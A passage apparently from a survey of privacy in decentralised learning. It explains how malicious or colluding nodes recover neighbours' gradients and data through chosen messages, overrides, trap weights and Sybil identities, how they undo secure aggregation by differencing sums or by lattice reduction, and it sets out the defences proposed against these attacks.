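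## What a malicious node gains by choosing what it sends

The observers in the earlier sections followed the protocol. A node that breaks it can work out the mixing weights by sending numbers of its choice and watching how its neighbours' values change. It can also change the parameters at which a neighbour computes its next gradient, so that the gradient reveals more about the neighbour's data.

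### Finding the mixing weights

Lou and colleagues doubted that a node would know W, but they showed how a malicious node can find it. Their node, here M, receives from every other node, and every other node gives some weight to M's messages. M stops training and sends a sequence of numbers that it chose in advance. If h(t) lists the other nodes' values in round t and s(t) is the number M sends, plain averaging gives

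h(t+1) = A h(t) + b s(t),

where A holds the weights that the other nodes give one another and b holds the weights they give M. M knows h(t), h(t+1) and s(t), so after enough rounds it can solve these linear equations for A and b.

Take the fully linked three-node network with gradients switched off. P and Q hold 1 and 2, and M sends 0. The next values are 0.9 and 1.1. M sends 0 again, and they become 0.67 and 0.64. If P gives weights w_P, w_Q and w_M to the three nodes, M has these equations:

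w_P + 2w_Q = 0.9

0.9w_P + 1.1w_Q = 0.67

w_P + w_Q + w_M = 1

The only solution is 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. Q's values give Q's row in the same way.

M did not need to choose its messages here, because P and Q started from different values. Choosing matters when all nodes start from the same value. If every node holds 1 and M honestly sends 1, nothing changes and M learns nothing. If M sends 0 instead, P moves to 0.7 and Q to 0.6, so M learns that they give it weights of 0.3 and 0.4. When M sends 0 again, P moves to 0.47, and M can solve for the remaining weights in P's row.

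For a network of n nodes, Lou and colleagues use a sequence of n − 1 zeros followed by n ones. The attack succeeds if the vectors b, Ab, …, A^(n−2)b are linearly independent, a condition control theorists call controllability. If M sends a single pulse, b describes its effect on the other nodes after one round, Ab after two rounds, and so on. If these effects are independent, M can steer the other nodes to any combination of values and so collect enough different equations. In the example, b is (0.3, 0.4) and Ab is (0.23, 0.23), which are not multiples of each other, so the condition holds.

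This holds for almost all weights. It fails whenever three or more nodes average together and all the others give M the same weight, as with equal weights on a fully linked graph, because M's pulses then move them all equally. This exception protects nobody in practice, since an attacker would guess equal weights first.

### Why shrinking steps help, and what they help with

During training, each node's gradient step also moves its value, but M's equations leave that step out. If gradients are bounded, the resulting error in the estimated weights shrinks with the learning rate. Lou and colleagues therefore let the learning rate fall towards zero, a standard condition for this type of algorithm to converge, and have M repeat its sequence, so that later repetitions give better estimates. If P and Q have gradients of 3 and −1 in the first example, M estimates P's row as about (0.458, 0.206,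 0.336) at a learning rate of 0.01 and (0.496, 0.200, 0.303) at 0.001.

M cannot use these weights to recover the gradients from the same rounds. To recover a gradient, M has to divide by the learning rate, which magnifies the error in the weights by as much as the small learning rate had reduced it. In the three-node example, M would conclude that P's gradient was zero, because it chose the weights that fit those rounds with a gradient of zero.

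A malicious node that keeps its records can use weights it estimates late in training to recover gradients from early rounds. Suppose M recorded an early round in which the learning rate was 0.1, the nodes held 1, 2 and 0, and P then sent 0.6. Using the weights it estimated when the learning rate was 0.001, M computes P's gradient as 2.97, close to the true value of 3.

With a constant learning rate, the estimate may not converge. M could send larger numbers to make the gradient steps matter less, but that would disrupt training and be easier to notice.

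Lou and colleagues work out the case of a single parameter. A neural network has thousands or millions, all sharing the same mixing weights, so every round gives M thousands of equations for the few weights in P's row. An honest-but-curious node could estimate the weights from those equations without sending anything false, as long as the nodes' models differ by much more than a gradient step. Pasquini and colleagues already do this for equal weights when they search for a victim's neighbours. Feng, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *From Models to Network Topologies*, also infer the communication graph from the models that nodes exchange. For large models, I therefore expect chosen messages to matter mainly near consensus, when the nodes' models are too similar for an honest-but-curious node to separate the weights.

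Even by sending false messages, M cannot determine P's gradient with certainty if Q does not send to M. M receives the same messages in the altered history from the earlier section as in the original, so it would send the same replies in both, true or false. M can still improve its estimate by sending messages that push P to parameters where P's gradient is larger. If it is a hundred times larger, the same uncertainty about Q's value is a hundred times smaller relative to the gradient.

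### Amplifying a neighbour's own data

A malicious node M's influence on its neighbour P depends on M's weight in P's average. Pasquini and colleagues point out that a node averaging m models equally gives each a weight of 1/m. In federated learning, m is the number of participants in the round, while on a torus it is only five. A malicious node can also send a different message to each neighbour, whereas a malicious participant in federated learning can send only one update to the server.

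Pasquini and colleagues use this influence in what they call an echo attack, in which the attacker sends the victim's own contribution back to it. If M returned P's last message unchanged, P's model would have a weight of 0.8 in its next average instead of 0.5. In the researchers' version, the attacker returns the exaggerated model from the previous section, from which it has subtracted what its other neighbours have in common. On a torus, this raises the weight of the victim's own model from 1/5 to 1. The subtracted models roughly cancel those of the victim's other neighbours if the two groups are similar. The victim then trains almost as if it were alone and memorises its own examples.

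The attacker needs only a link to the victim. It does not need data, knowledge of the graph or a model of its own to train. An attacker whose only neighbour is the victim has nothing to subtract and has to return the plain model, which worked somewhat less well.

On a torus of 36 nodes training on CIFAR-100, the gap between training and test accuracy was on average about ten times larger for the victim than for the other nodes. Membership inference became much more accurate and stayed so at consensus, where a passive attacker loses its advantage. By then the echoes had pulled the whole network's model towards the victim's data. Victims with few neighbours were affected most, which is why results on the social network varied widely.

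Raynal, Pasquini and Troncoso (2023), in *Can Decentralized Learning be more robust than Federated Learning?*, describe a related attack that isolates one node completely. The attacker, which they assume sees every message, cancels the contributions of the victim's neighbours and leaves the victim with only its own model. It also sends the other nodes messages that hide the victim's absence. In a test with eight honest nodes and one attacker, each node held different handwritten digits, so a node on its own could not learn the rest. The isolated node recognised only 9–24% of digits, compared with an average of 63–87% without an attack. Raynal and colleagues were interested in damage, but a model that has learned only from its owner's data is also an ideal target for membership inference.

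An attacker's position in the graph affects its influence beyond its direct neighbours. *Optimizing Byzantine Node Placement in Decentralized Federated Learning* (2026) scores a set of malicious nodes by summing the mixing weight that reaches honest nodes from them over all training rounds. Two well-connected nodes in the same part of the graph can have less influence by this score than two less connected nodes far apart. The paper is about sabotage, but echoed models spread along the same routes.

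### Taking control of a neighbour's model

An attacker that receives everything that enters the victim's average knows what the average would be without its own message, so it can choose a message that moves the average to any value it likes. Suppose the victim P and another node Q send 1 and 2, which together contribute 0.9 to P's average, and the attacker M's message has a weight of 0.3. To move P's average to 1.5, M sends 2. Pasquini and colleagues call this a state-override attack. By doing the same for every parameter, the attacker can replace the victim's whole model.

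The override lets the attacker choose the parameters at which the victim computes its gradient. It requires the same position as exact gradient recovery, so it does not expose any gradient that the attacker could not already compute. The attack takes two exchanges, one to plant the parameters and one to receive the victim's next message. The difference between that message and the planted parameters gives the gradient. An attacker in the right position can do this to several neighbours at once by sending each a different message.

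Strictly speaking, the attacker has to send last, after seeing the round's other messages. If the protocol makes everyone send at the same time, the attacker can approximate those messages with the previous round's. In Pasquini and colleagues' test on a small network, this approximation still gave the attacker control of at least 98.7% of the victim's state, and close to 100% towards the end of training, when messages change little between rounds.

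### Why planted parameters reveal more

As explained earlier, if only one example in a batch activates a neuron followed by a ReLU, that neuron reveals the example exactly. In an ordinary network this happens by chance, but whoever sets the parameters can make it likely.

If each of B examples activates a neuron independently with probability p, the chance that exactly one of them does is

B p (1 − p)^(B−1).

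If a neuron responds to each example with probability p, the chance that it responds to exactly one example in a batch of 100 is practically zero at p = 1/2. The chance is largest at p = 1/B, where B is the batch size, and is then about 37%. At that setting, some neurons respond to no examples, and 58% of the rest respond to exactly one. An attacker therefore wants neurons that respond to almost no inputs, with different neurons responding to different examples.

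Boenisch, Dziedzic and colleagues (2021), in *When the Curious Abandon Honesty*, do this with what they call trap weights. They make the negative weights of each neuron in the first fully connected layer slightly outweigh the positive ones, in a different random pattern for each neuron. With 1,000 neurons and batches of 100 photographs from ImageNet, a large image collection, 51.4% of the active neurons responded to a single example, compared with 4.4% for ordinary random weights. The attacker recovered 45.7% of the photographs exactly instead of 21.8%. (Ordinary weights do much better than the formula predicts, because real photographs do not activate neurons independently.)

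They also tested film reviews, using a text classifier. The table gives the share of reviews that the attacker recovered exactly:

| Reviews in the batch | Ordinary weights | Trap weights |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 90.0% | 100% |
| 50 | 55.2% | 96.2% |
| 100 | 25.4% | 65.4% |
| 200 | 12.8% | 25.5% |

Planted weights help most at intermediate batch sizes. Small batches leak even without them, and in very large batches most neurons still activate for several examples.

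Convolutional networks don't start with a fully connected layer, so Boenisch and colleagues set the convolutional layers to pass the image unchanged to the first fully connected layer. *ARES* (2026), a newer attack of this type, addresses the same limitation.

These attacks assume a malicious server that can send any model. Pasquini and colleagues showed that a neighbour can use them too. They combined the override with Boenisch and colleagues' planted weights and reconstructed photographs from a batch of 64. In their passive test, they had inverted a gradient from a batch of 16 smaller images.

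### Choosing neighbours and adding identities

Graphs that protect gradients in theory, such as the eight-dimensional hypercube, stop protecting them if the attacker can add links to its victim's other neighbours. Pasquini and colleagues therefore argue that designers need to constrain who connects to whom. They doubt that this is feasible without a central organiser, and a malicious organiser could design the graph to suit itself. Letting nodes choose their neighbours can also help honest nodes, if they can tell whom to trust and refuse everyone else. This may be easier for hospitals that know one another than for phones owned by strangers.

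Some networks use software to choose neighbours, giving each node a random, changing list of peers. *AUPE* (2026) describes how malicious nodes get their own identifiers into honest nodes' lists, and gives the example of the Eclipse attack on Bitcoin, in which attackers control all of a victim's connections. A protection called BASALT becomes less effective when more than 20% of the nodes are malicious. In decentralised SGD, attackers who control all of a victim's connections can compute its gradient in every round without falsifying the models they send.

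A limit on the number of links per node does not stop an attacker who can join several times. *Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning* (2023) studies Sybil attacks, in which one attacker creates many fake nodes because the network cannot verify identities. These nodes can collude without anyone else's cooperation. Isolating a gradient in the hypercube takes five colluding nodes, which is much less protection if one attacker can create all five than if each must be a separate hospital.

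Extra identities also increase an attacker's influence. If a victim averages five models equally and then accepts links from five fake nodes, the attacker supplies half of the average. An attacker with two identities can also defeat some forms of secure aggregation by comparing sums that differ only in the victim's message.

Checking identities before admission would prevent most of this. According to the 2023 paper, such checks are often cumbersome or require an invitation, which can slow adoption. That is a serious drawback for an app that trains in the background on millions of phones, but not for a consortium of hospitals that has to sign contracts anyway.

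### What the victim can notice

A victim cannot detect a passive attacker from the messages the attacker sends. The same is true of a different kind of decentralised training, in which each device holds a few layers of a large language model and passes intermediate results to the next. In *Stealing Training Data from Large Language Models in Decentralized Training* (2025), a malicious device reconstructs training text from the results it receives, without disrupting training.

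False messages can leave traces, but ordinary decentralised SGD does not check for them. An override should stand out because, to move the victim's average by some amount, the attacker has to change its message by that amount divided by the message's weight in that average, which on a torus means five times as much. A malicious server does not have this problem, because participants adopt its model directly. An unchanged echo would be even easier to spot, since the victim would receive its own message back. More careful attacks are harder to distinguish from a neighbour with unusual data.

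The victim can also examine its model after averaging. Raynal and colleagues' attacker used overrides to replace every honest node's model with zeros, and accuracy fell to 9.8%, no better than guessing among ten digits. A test would reveal that. But an attacker who wants data needs control for only one gradient step, so the node has to check between averaging and training, before it sends anything computed at the planted parameters.

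Wang and Li (*Hear No Evil*, 2025) propose such a check for federated learning, based on statistics of the parameters. They think attacks with planted parameters cannot be both very effective and hard to detect under realistic conditions. For example, convolutional filters that pass an image through unchanged are easy to test for because they have one large entry and the rest are close to zero. Attacks that add a layer usually fail because standard software rejects or ignores parameters that do not fit the participant's own network.

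Another check compares the largest gradient of any single example in the batch with the sum of the others, layer by layer, and flags an attack if the ratio exceeds 1. Wang and Li found that it missed one attack whose planted weights had an obvious regular pattern. That attack separates many examples at once, so no single example dominates the gradient.

The hardest case is SEER, which finds its malicious parameters by training instead of by a fixed rule, so they look like those of an ordinary model. It can extract an image from a batch of 512. Wang and Li argue that SEER depends on batch normalisation, which many newer networks avoid, and on participants taking only one gradient step per round. Federated participants usually take many steps, but every node in basic decentralised SGD takes exactly one, so the second requirement is less reassuring here.

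Much of this evidence comes from the server setting, and the published attacks by neighbours do not show how often a victim would notice. A node that compared each incoming message with its own model, and tested the average before training on it, would probably catch a crude override. It would be less likely to catch an attacker who makes small changes over many rounds, because every neighbour's model differs somewhat from its own.

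### Passive, colluding and malicious nodes compared

Colluding mainly gives attackers a wider view, while false messages mainly make the victim's own messages more revealing:

| What the attacker wants | One passive node | Passive coalition | One malicious node |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixing weights | Its own row, and others if it can fit them to the messages | All members' rows, and a larger record to fit | Can find them by sending chosen values if it receives from everyone |
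| A neighbour's first gradient after a common start | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A neighbour's gradient in every round | If it receives from all the victim's neighbours | If its members together do | Same as a passive node, unless it can add links or identities |
| Gradients of distant nodes | Approximately, if gradients nearly repeat and it knows W | The same, for more nodes | No demonstrated advantage |
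| Membership in a neighbour's data | Better than from a shared model, until consensus | The same, for more neighbours | Much better, even at consensus |
| Examples from a recovered gradient | Depends on the model and the batch | The same | More examples and larger batches, if it can plant parameters |
| Risk of detection | None from its messages | None from its messages | Depends on whether nodes check |

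False messages may even hinder El Mrini and colleagues' attack on distant nodes. The attack needs the gradients to stay nearly constant, but a malicious node that keeps moving its neighbours' parameters also changes the gradients.

Colluding attackers can also send false messages. On a grid whose edges wrap around, three colluders can isolate any node's gradient. At least one of them must be the victim's neighbour, because they need the victim's own messages. That neighbour can use what the other two receive to override the victim's model, which lets the three choose the parameters at which the victim computes its gradient.

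## Secure aggregation among neighbours and how the graph can undo it

Most of the attacks in the earlier sections start from a neighbour's individual message. Secure aggregation hides that message by using a cryptographic protocol that gives a node only the sum of its neighbours' messages. It adds no noise, so training proceeds almost exactly as before. But each node receives a different sum, and colluding nodes can sometimes combine their sums to recover the individual messages.

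### Masks that cancel

Suppose P, Q and R hold the numbers 12, 30 and 25, and M should learn only their total. All arithmetic is modulo 100, so every result wraps round to a number from 0 to 99. Each pair of senders agrees on a random number, called a mask, which one of them adds and the other subtracts:

| Sender | Number | Mask of P and Q | Mask of P and R | Mask of Q and R | Message to M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
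| P | 12 | +57 | +81 | | 50 |
| Q | 30 | −57 | | +20 | 93 |
| R | 25 | | −81 | −20 | 24 |

The messages add up to 167, which wraps round to 67, the correct total. M learns nothing from P's message alone, because random masks make every message from 0 to 99 equally likely whatever number P holds. This is why the method needs whole numbers that wrap round, as *Federated Learning with Autotuned Communication-Efficient Secure Aggregation* (2019) explains. Model parameters are decimals, so nodes first convert them, for example by keeping six decimal places and dropping the point.

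If Q colludes with M, they know the masks 57 and 20, but the mask P shares with R still hides P's number. Q and M can subtract Q's 30 from the total and learn that P's and R's numbers add up to 37.

A model with a million parameters needs a million masks per pair. *DisAgg* (2026) describes how SecAgg, the first practical protocol of this kind, avoids sending them. Each pair agrees on a short secret key, and both nodes expand it into the same long list of random-looking numbers.

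When a node drops out, its partners' masks have nothing to cancel against. In *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (2016), each node gives the others shares of its secrets in advance, so that enough of the remaining nodes can together rebuild the missing masks. But if the missing node's message was only late, the receiver would end up with both the message and the masks that hide it. Each node therefore adds another mask of its own, and the others help to reveal either a node's shared masks or its extra mask, but never both.

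### One sum per neighbourhood

In federated learning, every message goes to the server, so all the masks cancel there. In a sparse graph, node P may share a mask with Q and then send its message to a neighbour that never hears from Q, so the mask doesn't cancel. *Communication-Efficient Secure Aggregation in Decentralized Learning* (Biswas, Kermarrec and colleagues, 2024) solves this by having senders choose their masks according to the receiver. Before P sends its parameters to M, it agrees on masks with M's other neighbours. Nodes must therefore also communicate with their neighbours' neighbours.

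To produce a weighted average, each sender can multiply its parameters by its weight before masking them. In the three-node network from the earlier sections, where P holds 1, Q holds 2 and M gives them weights of 0.4 and 0.3, M receives only the sum, 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.0. It cannot compute P's gradient by subtraction, because it never sees P's next message. Pasquini and colleagues agree that secure aggregation can stop exact gradient recovery, the subtraction that sharpens membership inference, and the override attack. (It also stops honest nodes from checking one another's messages for manipulation.)

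Secure aggregation reduces accuracy only slightly. Biswas and colleagues trained models with up to 124 million parameters on networks of 32 or 48 nodes, with each node sending only some of its parameters to reduce traffic. Accuracy was at most 0.46 percentage points lower than with decentralised SGD that sent the same share, a drop they attribute to rounding. Nodes sent 7–35% more data.

They also measured how much a sum still reveals about membership. They attacked a neighbour's model, then repeated the attack after averaging that model with more and more of the other neighbours' models. Adding one other model weakened the attack considerably. With all the neighbours included, the chance that the attack ranked a random member above a random non-member was 0.24 lower than for the single model. As in Carevic and colleagues' test, the non-members came from more classes than the members, so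 part of this drop is probably because averaging hid the classes better, rather than the individual images.

### When only one neighbour is honest

If the receiver of a sum knows every term but one, it can find the last by subtraction. Suppose Q colludes with M in the example above. M subtracts Q's 0.6 from 1.0, divides the remaining 0.4 by P's weight of 0.4, and recovers P's parameter, 1. M can work out P's weight because its row of W sums to one and it knows all the other weights in the row. On graphs with one-way links, rows may not sum to one, and Yu and colleagues note that the attackers are then left with a short list of possible values.

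A colluder with d neighbours can do this if d − 1 of them collude with it. That takes two colluders in total on a ring, four on a grid whose edges wrap around, eight on an eight-dimensional hypercube and 255 in a clique of 256 nodes.

Biswas and colleagues counter this with a masking requirement, s. A node withholds any parameter that would carry fewer than s masks, and they state that this protects the node against s colluders. In practice, an s smaller than the number of colluders may be enough, because the colluders are unlikely to be clustered around one receiver. In simulated networks of 100 nodes with 25 neighbours each and 15 colluders, the chance that any honest node was at risk was 1.45% with s = 9. With s = 13 or more, they found no node at risk in 250,000 simulations.

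However, their simulation counts a node as at risk only if one of its colluding neighbours has at least s colluding neighbours of its own. Neither the simulation nor their guarantee covers attacks that combine the sums of different receivers. Suppose colluder A receives from four honest nodes, V, X, Y and Z, while colluder B receives from only X, Y and Z. Every message carries at least two masks, which should be enough against two colluders. But the nodes in this protocol average with equal weights, so subtracting B's sum from A's gives V's model.

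### Differencing overlapping sums

Pasquini and colleagues describe the same attack and point out that it works regardless of how the nodes compute the sums, even on trusted hardware. An attacker that can choose its neighbours and run two nodes can set up the overlap deliberately.

Colluders can recover individual values even when no two of their sums differ by only one node. *Topology-Based Reconstruction Prevention for Decentralised Learning* (Dekker, Erkin and Conti, 2023) gives an example in which three colluders each receive the sum of a different pair of honest nodes' values. If V + X = 7, V + Y = 13 and X + Y = 8, the only solution is V = 6, X = 1 and Y = 7. Colluders can also find one node's value when they have too few sums to find all of them. Given V + X + Y, V + X + Z and Y + Z, they can add the first and last sums, subtract the second and halve the result to get Y, but they cannot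 separate V from X.

In Dekker and colleagues' model, each node wakes at random times, obtains the sum of its neighbours' values and then updates its own. Colluders can combine sums from different times as long as some of the values in them have not changed. The researchers generated random patterns of links between three passive colluders and 15 honest neighbours. In 11.0% of these patterns, the colluders could recover at least one neighbour's value, after an average of 8.8 summations each. Only the colluders' own neighbourhoods matter, so adding nodes elsewhere in the network gives no protection.

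The 11.0% shows that overlaps can be useful to colluders even when nobody planned them. It is not the risk for any particular network, because it assumes that no value changes while the colluders collect their sums and weights all the link patterns without regard to how often they would occur in practice.

### Removing short cycles

Colluders can cancel an unknown value only by using another sum that contains it, and that sum usually contains further unknowns that they must also cancel. If the links between colluders and honest nodes form no cycle, each new sum adds at least as many unknowns as it removes. Isolating a value therefore requires a cycle that alternates between colluders and honest nodes, such as the one formed when two colluders share two honest neighbours. With k colluders, such a cycle has at most 2k links.

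Dekker and colleagues turn this into a defence. They prove that k colluders cannot recover any honest node's value if the graph's girth, the length of its shortest cycle, is more than 2k links. Every cycle has at least three links, so a single passive node can never recover an honest node's value on a fixed graph. The theorem does not cover two colluders on the hypercube or the grid, because both have cycles of four links.

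The theorem assumes that each colluder has either no honest neighbours or at least two, which rules out the simple subtraction. If this assumption held, a ring of 256 nodes would withstand 127 colluders, because its only cycle has 256 links. But two adjacent colluders on the ring each have only one honest neighbour, which they can expose by subtraction.

No group of k colluders can carry out either attack if every node has at least k + 1 neighbours and the girth exceeds 2k. Only large networks can satisfy both conditions, because without short cycles every step outwards from a node reaches new nodes. Counting these nodes gives a minimum network size of 10 for two colluders, 53 for three and 426 for four. The conditions are not necessary, so a smaller network may still be safe. A designer can check a given graph and coalition by writing down the colluders' sums and row-reducing them.

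Removing short cycles also slows learning. Dekker and colleagues took random 50-node graphs, deleted links until no cycle was shorter than a chosen length, and simulated plain averaging. The number of rounds needed for all values to agree rose considerably as this minimum length increased, then levelled off once no cycles remained. They judge that the delay may be excessive for some applications.

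Changing the graph during training weakens secure aggregation, because a node that receives sums over three different sets of neighbours can learn as much as three colluders with fixed neighbours. But in Touat and colleagues' experiments, changing the graph also made membership inference harder, so keeping it fixed to protect secure aggregation can make membership inference easier.

A more basic limitation is that the theorem assumes the attackers know nothing about how the honest nodes' values change, but in decentralised learning much of the change comes from averaging, which is predictable. For example, the line P–M–Q has no cycles. Its nodes only average, with a weight of 0.2 on the link between M and P and 0.3 on the link between M and Q, and P and Q start with the values p and q. If M knows the weights and removes its own contribution, its secure sums give it 0.2p + 0.3q in one round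 and 0.16p + 0.21q in the next. As in the earlier example with these weights, the two sums determine both values, so one passive node can recover them even on a graph without cycles. The same would work in training if the gradients repeated exactly and M knew the starting parameters. Secure aggregation therefore gives an attack like El Mrini and colleagues' fewer equations, but does not rule it out.

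### When the weights are hidden too

In Dekker and colleagues' attack, the colluders know which nodes contribute to each sum, and every contribution has the same weight. A protocol could hide the weights, and one that uses anonymous relays could also hide who the neighbours are. The colluders would then hold different combinations of the same honest nodes' models without knowing the models or how they were combined. In *When Topology Betrays Privacy*, Yu and colleagues show that the colluders can sometimes work out both.

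The attack first simplifies the graph. Colluders with no honest neighbours contribute nothing, and those with exactly one can recover that neighbour's model by subtraction. This leaves one or more cores, in which every colluder has at least two honest neighbours.

Next, the attack turns the problem into one about whole numbers. Secure aggregation represents parameters as whole numbers, and the weights are usually simple fractions, so multiplying by a common denominator makes them whole numbers too. If all links have equal weight, each colluder now holds the sum of an unknown subset of unknown numbers. Recovering both the subsets and the numbers is known in cryptography as the hidden subset sum problem. If the weights are unequal, each unknown number in the sum is multiplied by a small whole number instead of just being included or left out.

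A small example shows how the weights come to light. Colluders A, B and C each receive a combination of the models of P and Q. P's first two parameters are 5 and 2, and Q's are 3 and 7. The colluders see only the last two columns:

| Colluder | Weight on P (tenths) | Weight on Q (tenths) | First parameter, times ten | Second parameter, times ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 11 | 16 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 13 | 11 |
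| C | 1 | 1 | 8 | 9 |

For both parameters, A's and B's numbers add up to three times C's. If the same relation holds for thousands of parameters, it is almost certainly a property of the weights. The weights A and B give to P must then add up to three times the weight C gives to P, and likewise for Q.

Lattice reduction can find such relations, and then the small whole-number vectors that satisfy them. A lattice is the set of all whole-number combinations of some given vectors, and lattice reduction is a standard family of methods for finding short vectors in it. Here the non-zero candidates with entries from 0 to 3 are (1, 2, 1), (2, 1, 1), (0, 3, 1), (3, 0, 1) and (3, 3, 2).

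Finally, the colluders use what they know about the network to discard wrong candidates. They know the weights they give to themselves and to one another, so they can work out that A, B and C give the honest nodes total weights of 3, 3 and 2 tenths. Two pairs of candidates add up to (3, 3, 2): the true pair, (1, 2, 1) and (2, 1, 1), and a false pair, (0, 3, 1) and (3, 0, 1). The false pair would leave A with only one honest neighbour. If the colluders know that A has two, they can discard the false pair and solve the equations, which gives 5 and 3 for the first parameter.

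They may still not know which model belongs to P and which to Q. If they had chosen the false pair, they would have got 4.33 and 3.67, which are blends of the two true values.

### How often the attack works

Yu and colleagues ran 100 trials for each setting on random graphs, choosing ones whose cores looked solvable. A trial counts as a success if all the true weight vectors are among the candidates. With unequal weights, the results were:

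| Nodes | Links | Share of nodes colluding | Trials with all true vectors found | Average number of candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 60% | 98% | 1,497 |
| 10 | 20 | 70% | 92% | 88 |
| 10 | 20 | 80% | 100% | 18 |
| 20 | 40 | 70% | 72% | 4,053 |
| 20 | 40 | 80% | 97% | 328 |

Colluders may find the true vectors without being able to tell which candidates they are. The researchers give details for ten graphs with six colluders among ten nodes, and the attack succeeded on nine of them. If the colluders knew who their neighbours were, between 1 and 100 combinations of candidates remained possible. If they knew only how many neighbours they had, between 4 and 750 remained. If they knew neither, between 22,392 and 11.6 million remained. With seven colluders, knowing the neighbours' identities left a single combination in seven of nine successful cases.

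Protocols based on pairwise masks usually reveal those identities, because nodes need to know who they are agreeing on keys with. If the weights are also equal, the colluders know the combinations in full and can solve the equations without lattice reduction.

A wrong combination can also leak data. In tests on photographs, several wrong combinations produced images that closely resembled the originals, perhaps because one node's model often dominates such combinations. The main tests used one training example per node, which is the easiest case for gradient inversion.

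The attack's main limit is that it needs many colluders. A core must contain at least as many colluders as honest nodes, because otherwise there are more unknown models than sums. In every setting in the table, the colluders are a clear majority. Collusion on that scale would be very unlikely among hospitals, but less so in an open network where one attacker can create many identities.

Network size is less of an obstacle. Random sparse networks of 100 or 200 nodes mostly broke up into cores of ten nodes or fewer, and the lattice calculations for ten nodes took less than a second on a personal computer. The time grows exponentially with the number of honest nodes in a core, so a large core would be much harder to attack.

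The colluders obtain exact updates only in the first round. After that, they obtain only the honest nodes' models, but they can still run membership inference on those models, which secure aggregation was meant to prevent.

### Noise before and after the sum

The effect of noise on this attack depends on whether it is added to the parameters or to the sums. Suppose P and Q each add noise to their own first parameter, so that 5 becomes 5.4 and 3 becomes 2.8. A, B and C now hold 11.0, 13.6 and 8.2. The first two still add up to three times the last, so the colluders can find the weights as before and recover the noisy values 5.4 and 2.8. If the noise is added to the sums instead, turning 11, 13 and 8 into 11.2, 12.9 and 8.1, the relation no longer holds exactly.

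Yu and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained on ten nodes with 5,000 images each. When each node added noise to its own update, the weights remained recoverable, and only the size of the noise protected the data. Noise in the aggregate prevented full recovery. The basic attack found none of the true weight vectors, while a version designed to tolerate small errors found 25–50% of them, too few to complete the attack. The researchers call this result preliminary, and a better noise-tolerant attack might recover more.

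Adding noise to the aggregate is also harder without a server. The receiver cannot add the noise, because it would already have the exact sum, so the protocol has to add noise before revealing the result. Neither test shows how much noise a formal guarantee such as differential privacy would require.

Rounding gives only limited protection. In Yu and colleagues' tests, rounding the sums to four decimal places defeated the error-tolerant attack, but with eight places the attack could still find all the true vectors. Protocols with pairwise masks, however, round each node's parameters before masking them, so the sums of the rounded values are exact and the relations between the sums remain intact, as they do when individual nodes add noise.

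### Why a fully connected graph resists, and what it costs

All these attacks need colluders with different views. If every node is linked to every other and all the weights are equal, every node receives the same average, so colluders learn nothing new by pooling what they receive. They can subtract their own contributions, but that leaves only the sum of the honest nodes' models. Repeated gradients do not help them either, because swapping two honest nodes' data would not change what the colluders receive.

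Both conditions are necessary. The three-node network is fully linked, but its weights differ from row to row, so colluders in a larger network of that kind would hold different combinations.

The strongest proofs also concern fully connected networks. *Information-Theoretic Secure Aggregation in Decentralized Networks* (2026) works out the least communication and the shortest secret keys needed for all nodes to learn the total while colluders learn nothing more. *Information-Theoretic Decentralized Secure Aggregation with User Dropouts* (2026) allows for nodes that drop out, and shows that secure aggregation is possible only if U > T + 1, where T is the number of colluders and U is the number of nodes that can be relied on to stay. Both papers leave sparse networks, where masks have to cancel within each neighbourhood, to future work.

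Pasquini and colleagues conclude that private decentralised learning needs a fully connected graph, and that this defeats its purpose. Each node would have to communicate as much as a federated server, and do the cryptographic work as well, just to match the privacy of federated learning. A fully connected network of 256 nodes would need 32,640 links, compared with 1,024 in the hypercube and 256 to a central server.

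This is a strong argument for large networks. It is weaker for a consortium of six hospitals, which would need only 15 links to connect every pair and may have no server that all of them trust. Dekker and colleagues' theorem also shows that sparse graphs can prevent differencing too, if they have no short cycles. But learning on those graphs is slow, and they do not protect nodes whose values change predictably. Adding links speeds up learning but creates partly overlapping neighbourhoods, which colluders can exploit until the graph is nearly complete.

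Even a complete graph is safe only if nodes report drop-outs honestly. Pasquini and colleagues point out that, when two nodes are malicious, one can pretend that the victim has dropped out. A protocol that tolerates drop-outs then gives that node a sum without the victim's model, while its partner receives the full sum. Subtracting one sum from the other gives them the victim's model. To prevent this, the honest nodes would have to agree on who has dropped out before they help anyone remove the masks, which adds another exchange to the round.

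## Adding noise: differential privacy on a network

Secure aggregation hides the message that contains a gradient. Alternatively, each node can add random noise to its gradient before sending it, so that the message its neighbours read is unreliable. Differential privacy is the standard way to measure how much protection the noise gives. Its guarantee does not depend on what the attacker already knows or how sophisticated the attack is. The drawback is that the noise also ends up in the model.

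### What the guarantee covers

Call two data sets neighbouring if they differ in one record. A randomised algorithm A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for all neighbouring data sets D and D′ and every set S of possible outputs,

P[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε P[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

In decentralised learning, the output is everything the observer sees during training. A smaller privacy budget, ε, means stronger privacy. With ε = 0.3, replacing a patient's record with another changes the probability of anything the observer might see by a factor of at most about 1.35, apart from a small allowance δ, often 10⁻⁵.

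*Mitigating Privacy–Utility Trade-off in Decentralized Federated Learning via f-Differential Privacy* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this record-level guarantee from a user-level one, in which neighbouring data sets may differ in everything a single node holds. A hospital needs the record-level guarantee to protect individual patients. If it also wants to hide which diseases it treats, it needs the user-level guarantee, which requires much more noise.

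Noise can only hide a change of limited size, so nodes first clip their gradients. If ‖g‖ is the length of the gradient and C is the chosen limit, clipping replaces g with

min(1, C/‖g‖) g.

Clipping with C = 1 turns the gradient (3, 4), which has length 5, into (0.6, 0.8). Two clipped gradients differ by at most 2C. If a node clips each example's gradient separately and then averages over B examples, replacing one record moves the average by at most 2C/B. Larger batches therefore reduce the noise needed for record-level privacy, but not for user-level privacy, where the whole batch can change.

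The Gaussian mechanism then adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every entry of the gradient. The strength of the privacy guarantee depends only on μ = Δ/σ, where the sensitivity Δ is the largest possible change in the gradient. Bellet and colleagues state their guarantees in terms of μ, which means that telling D from D′ must be at least as hard as telling, from a single draw, whether a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 has a mean of 0 or μ. With δ = 10⁻⁵, a μ of 0.5 corresponds to an ε of about 2, and a μ of 2 to about 10.

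### Why rounds count together

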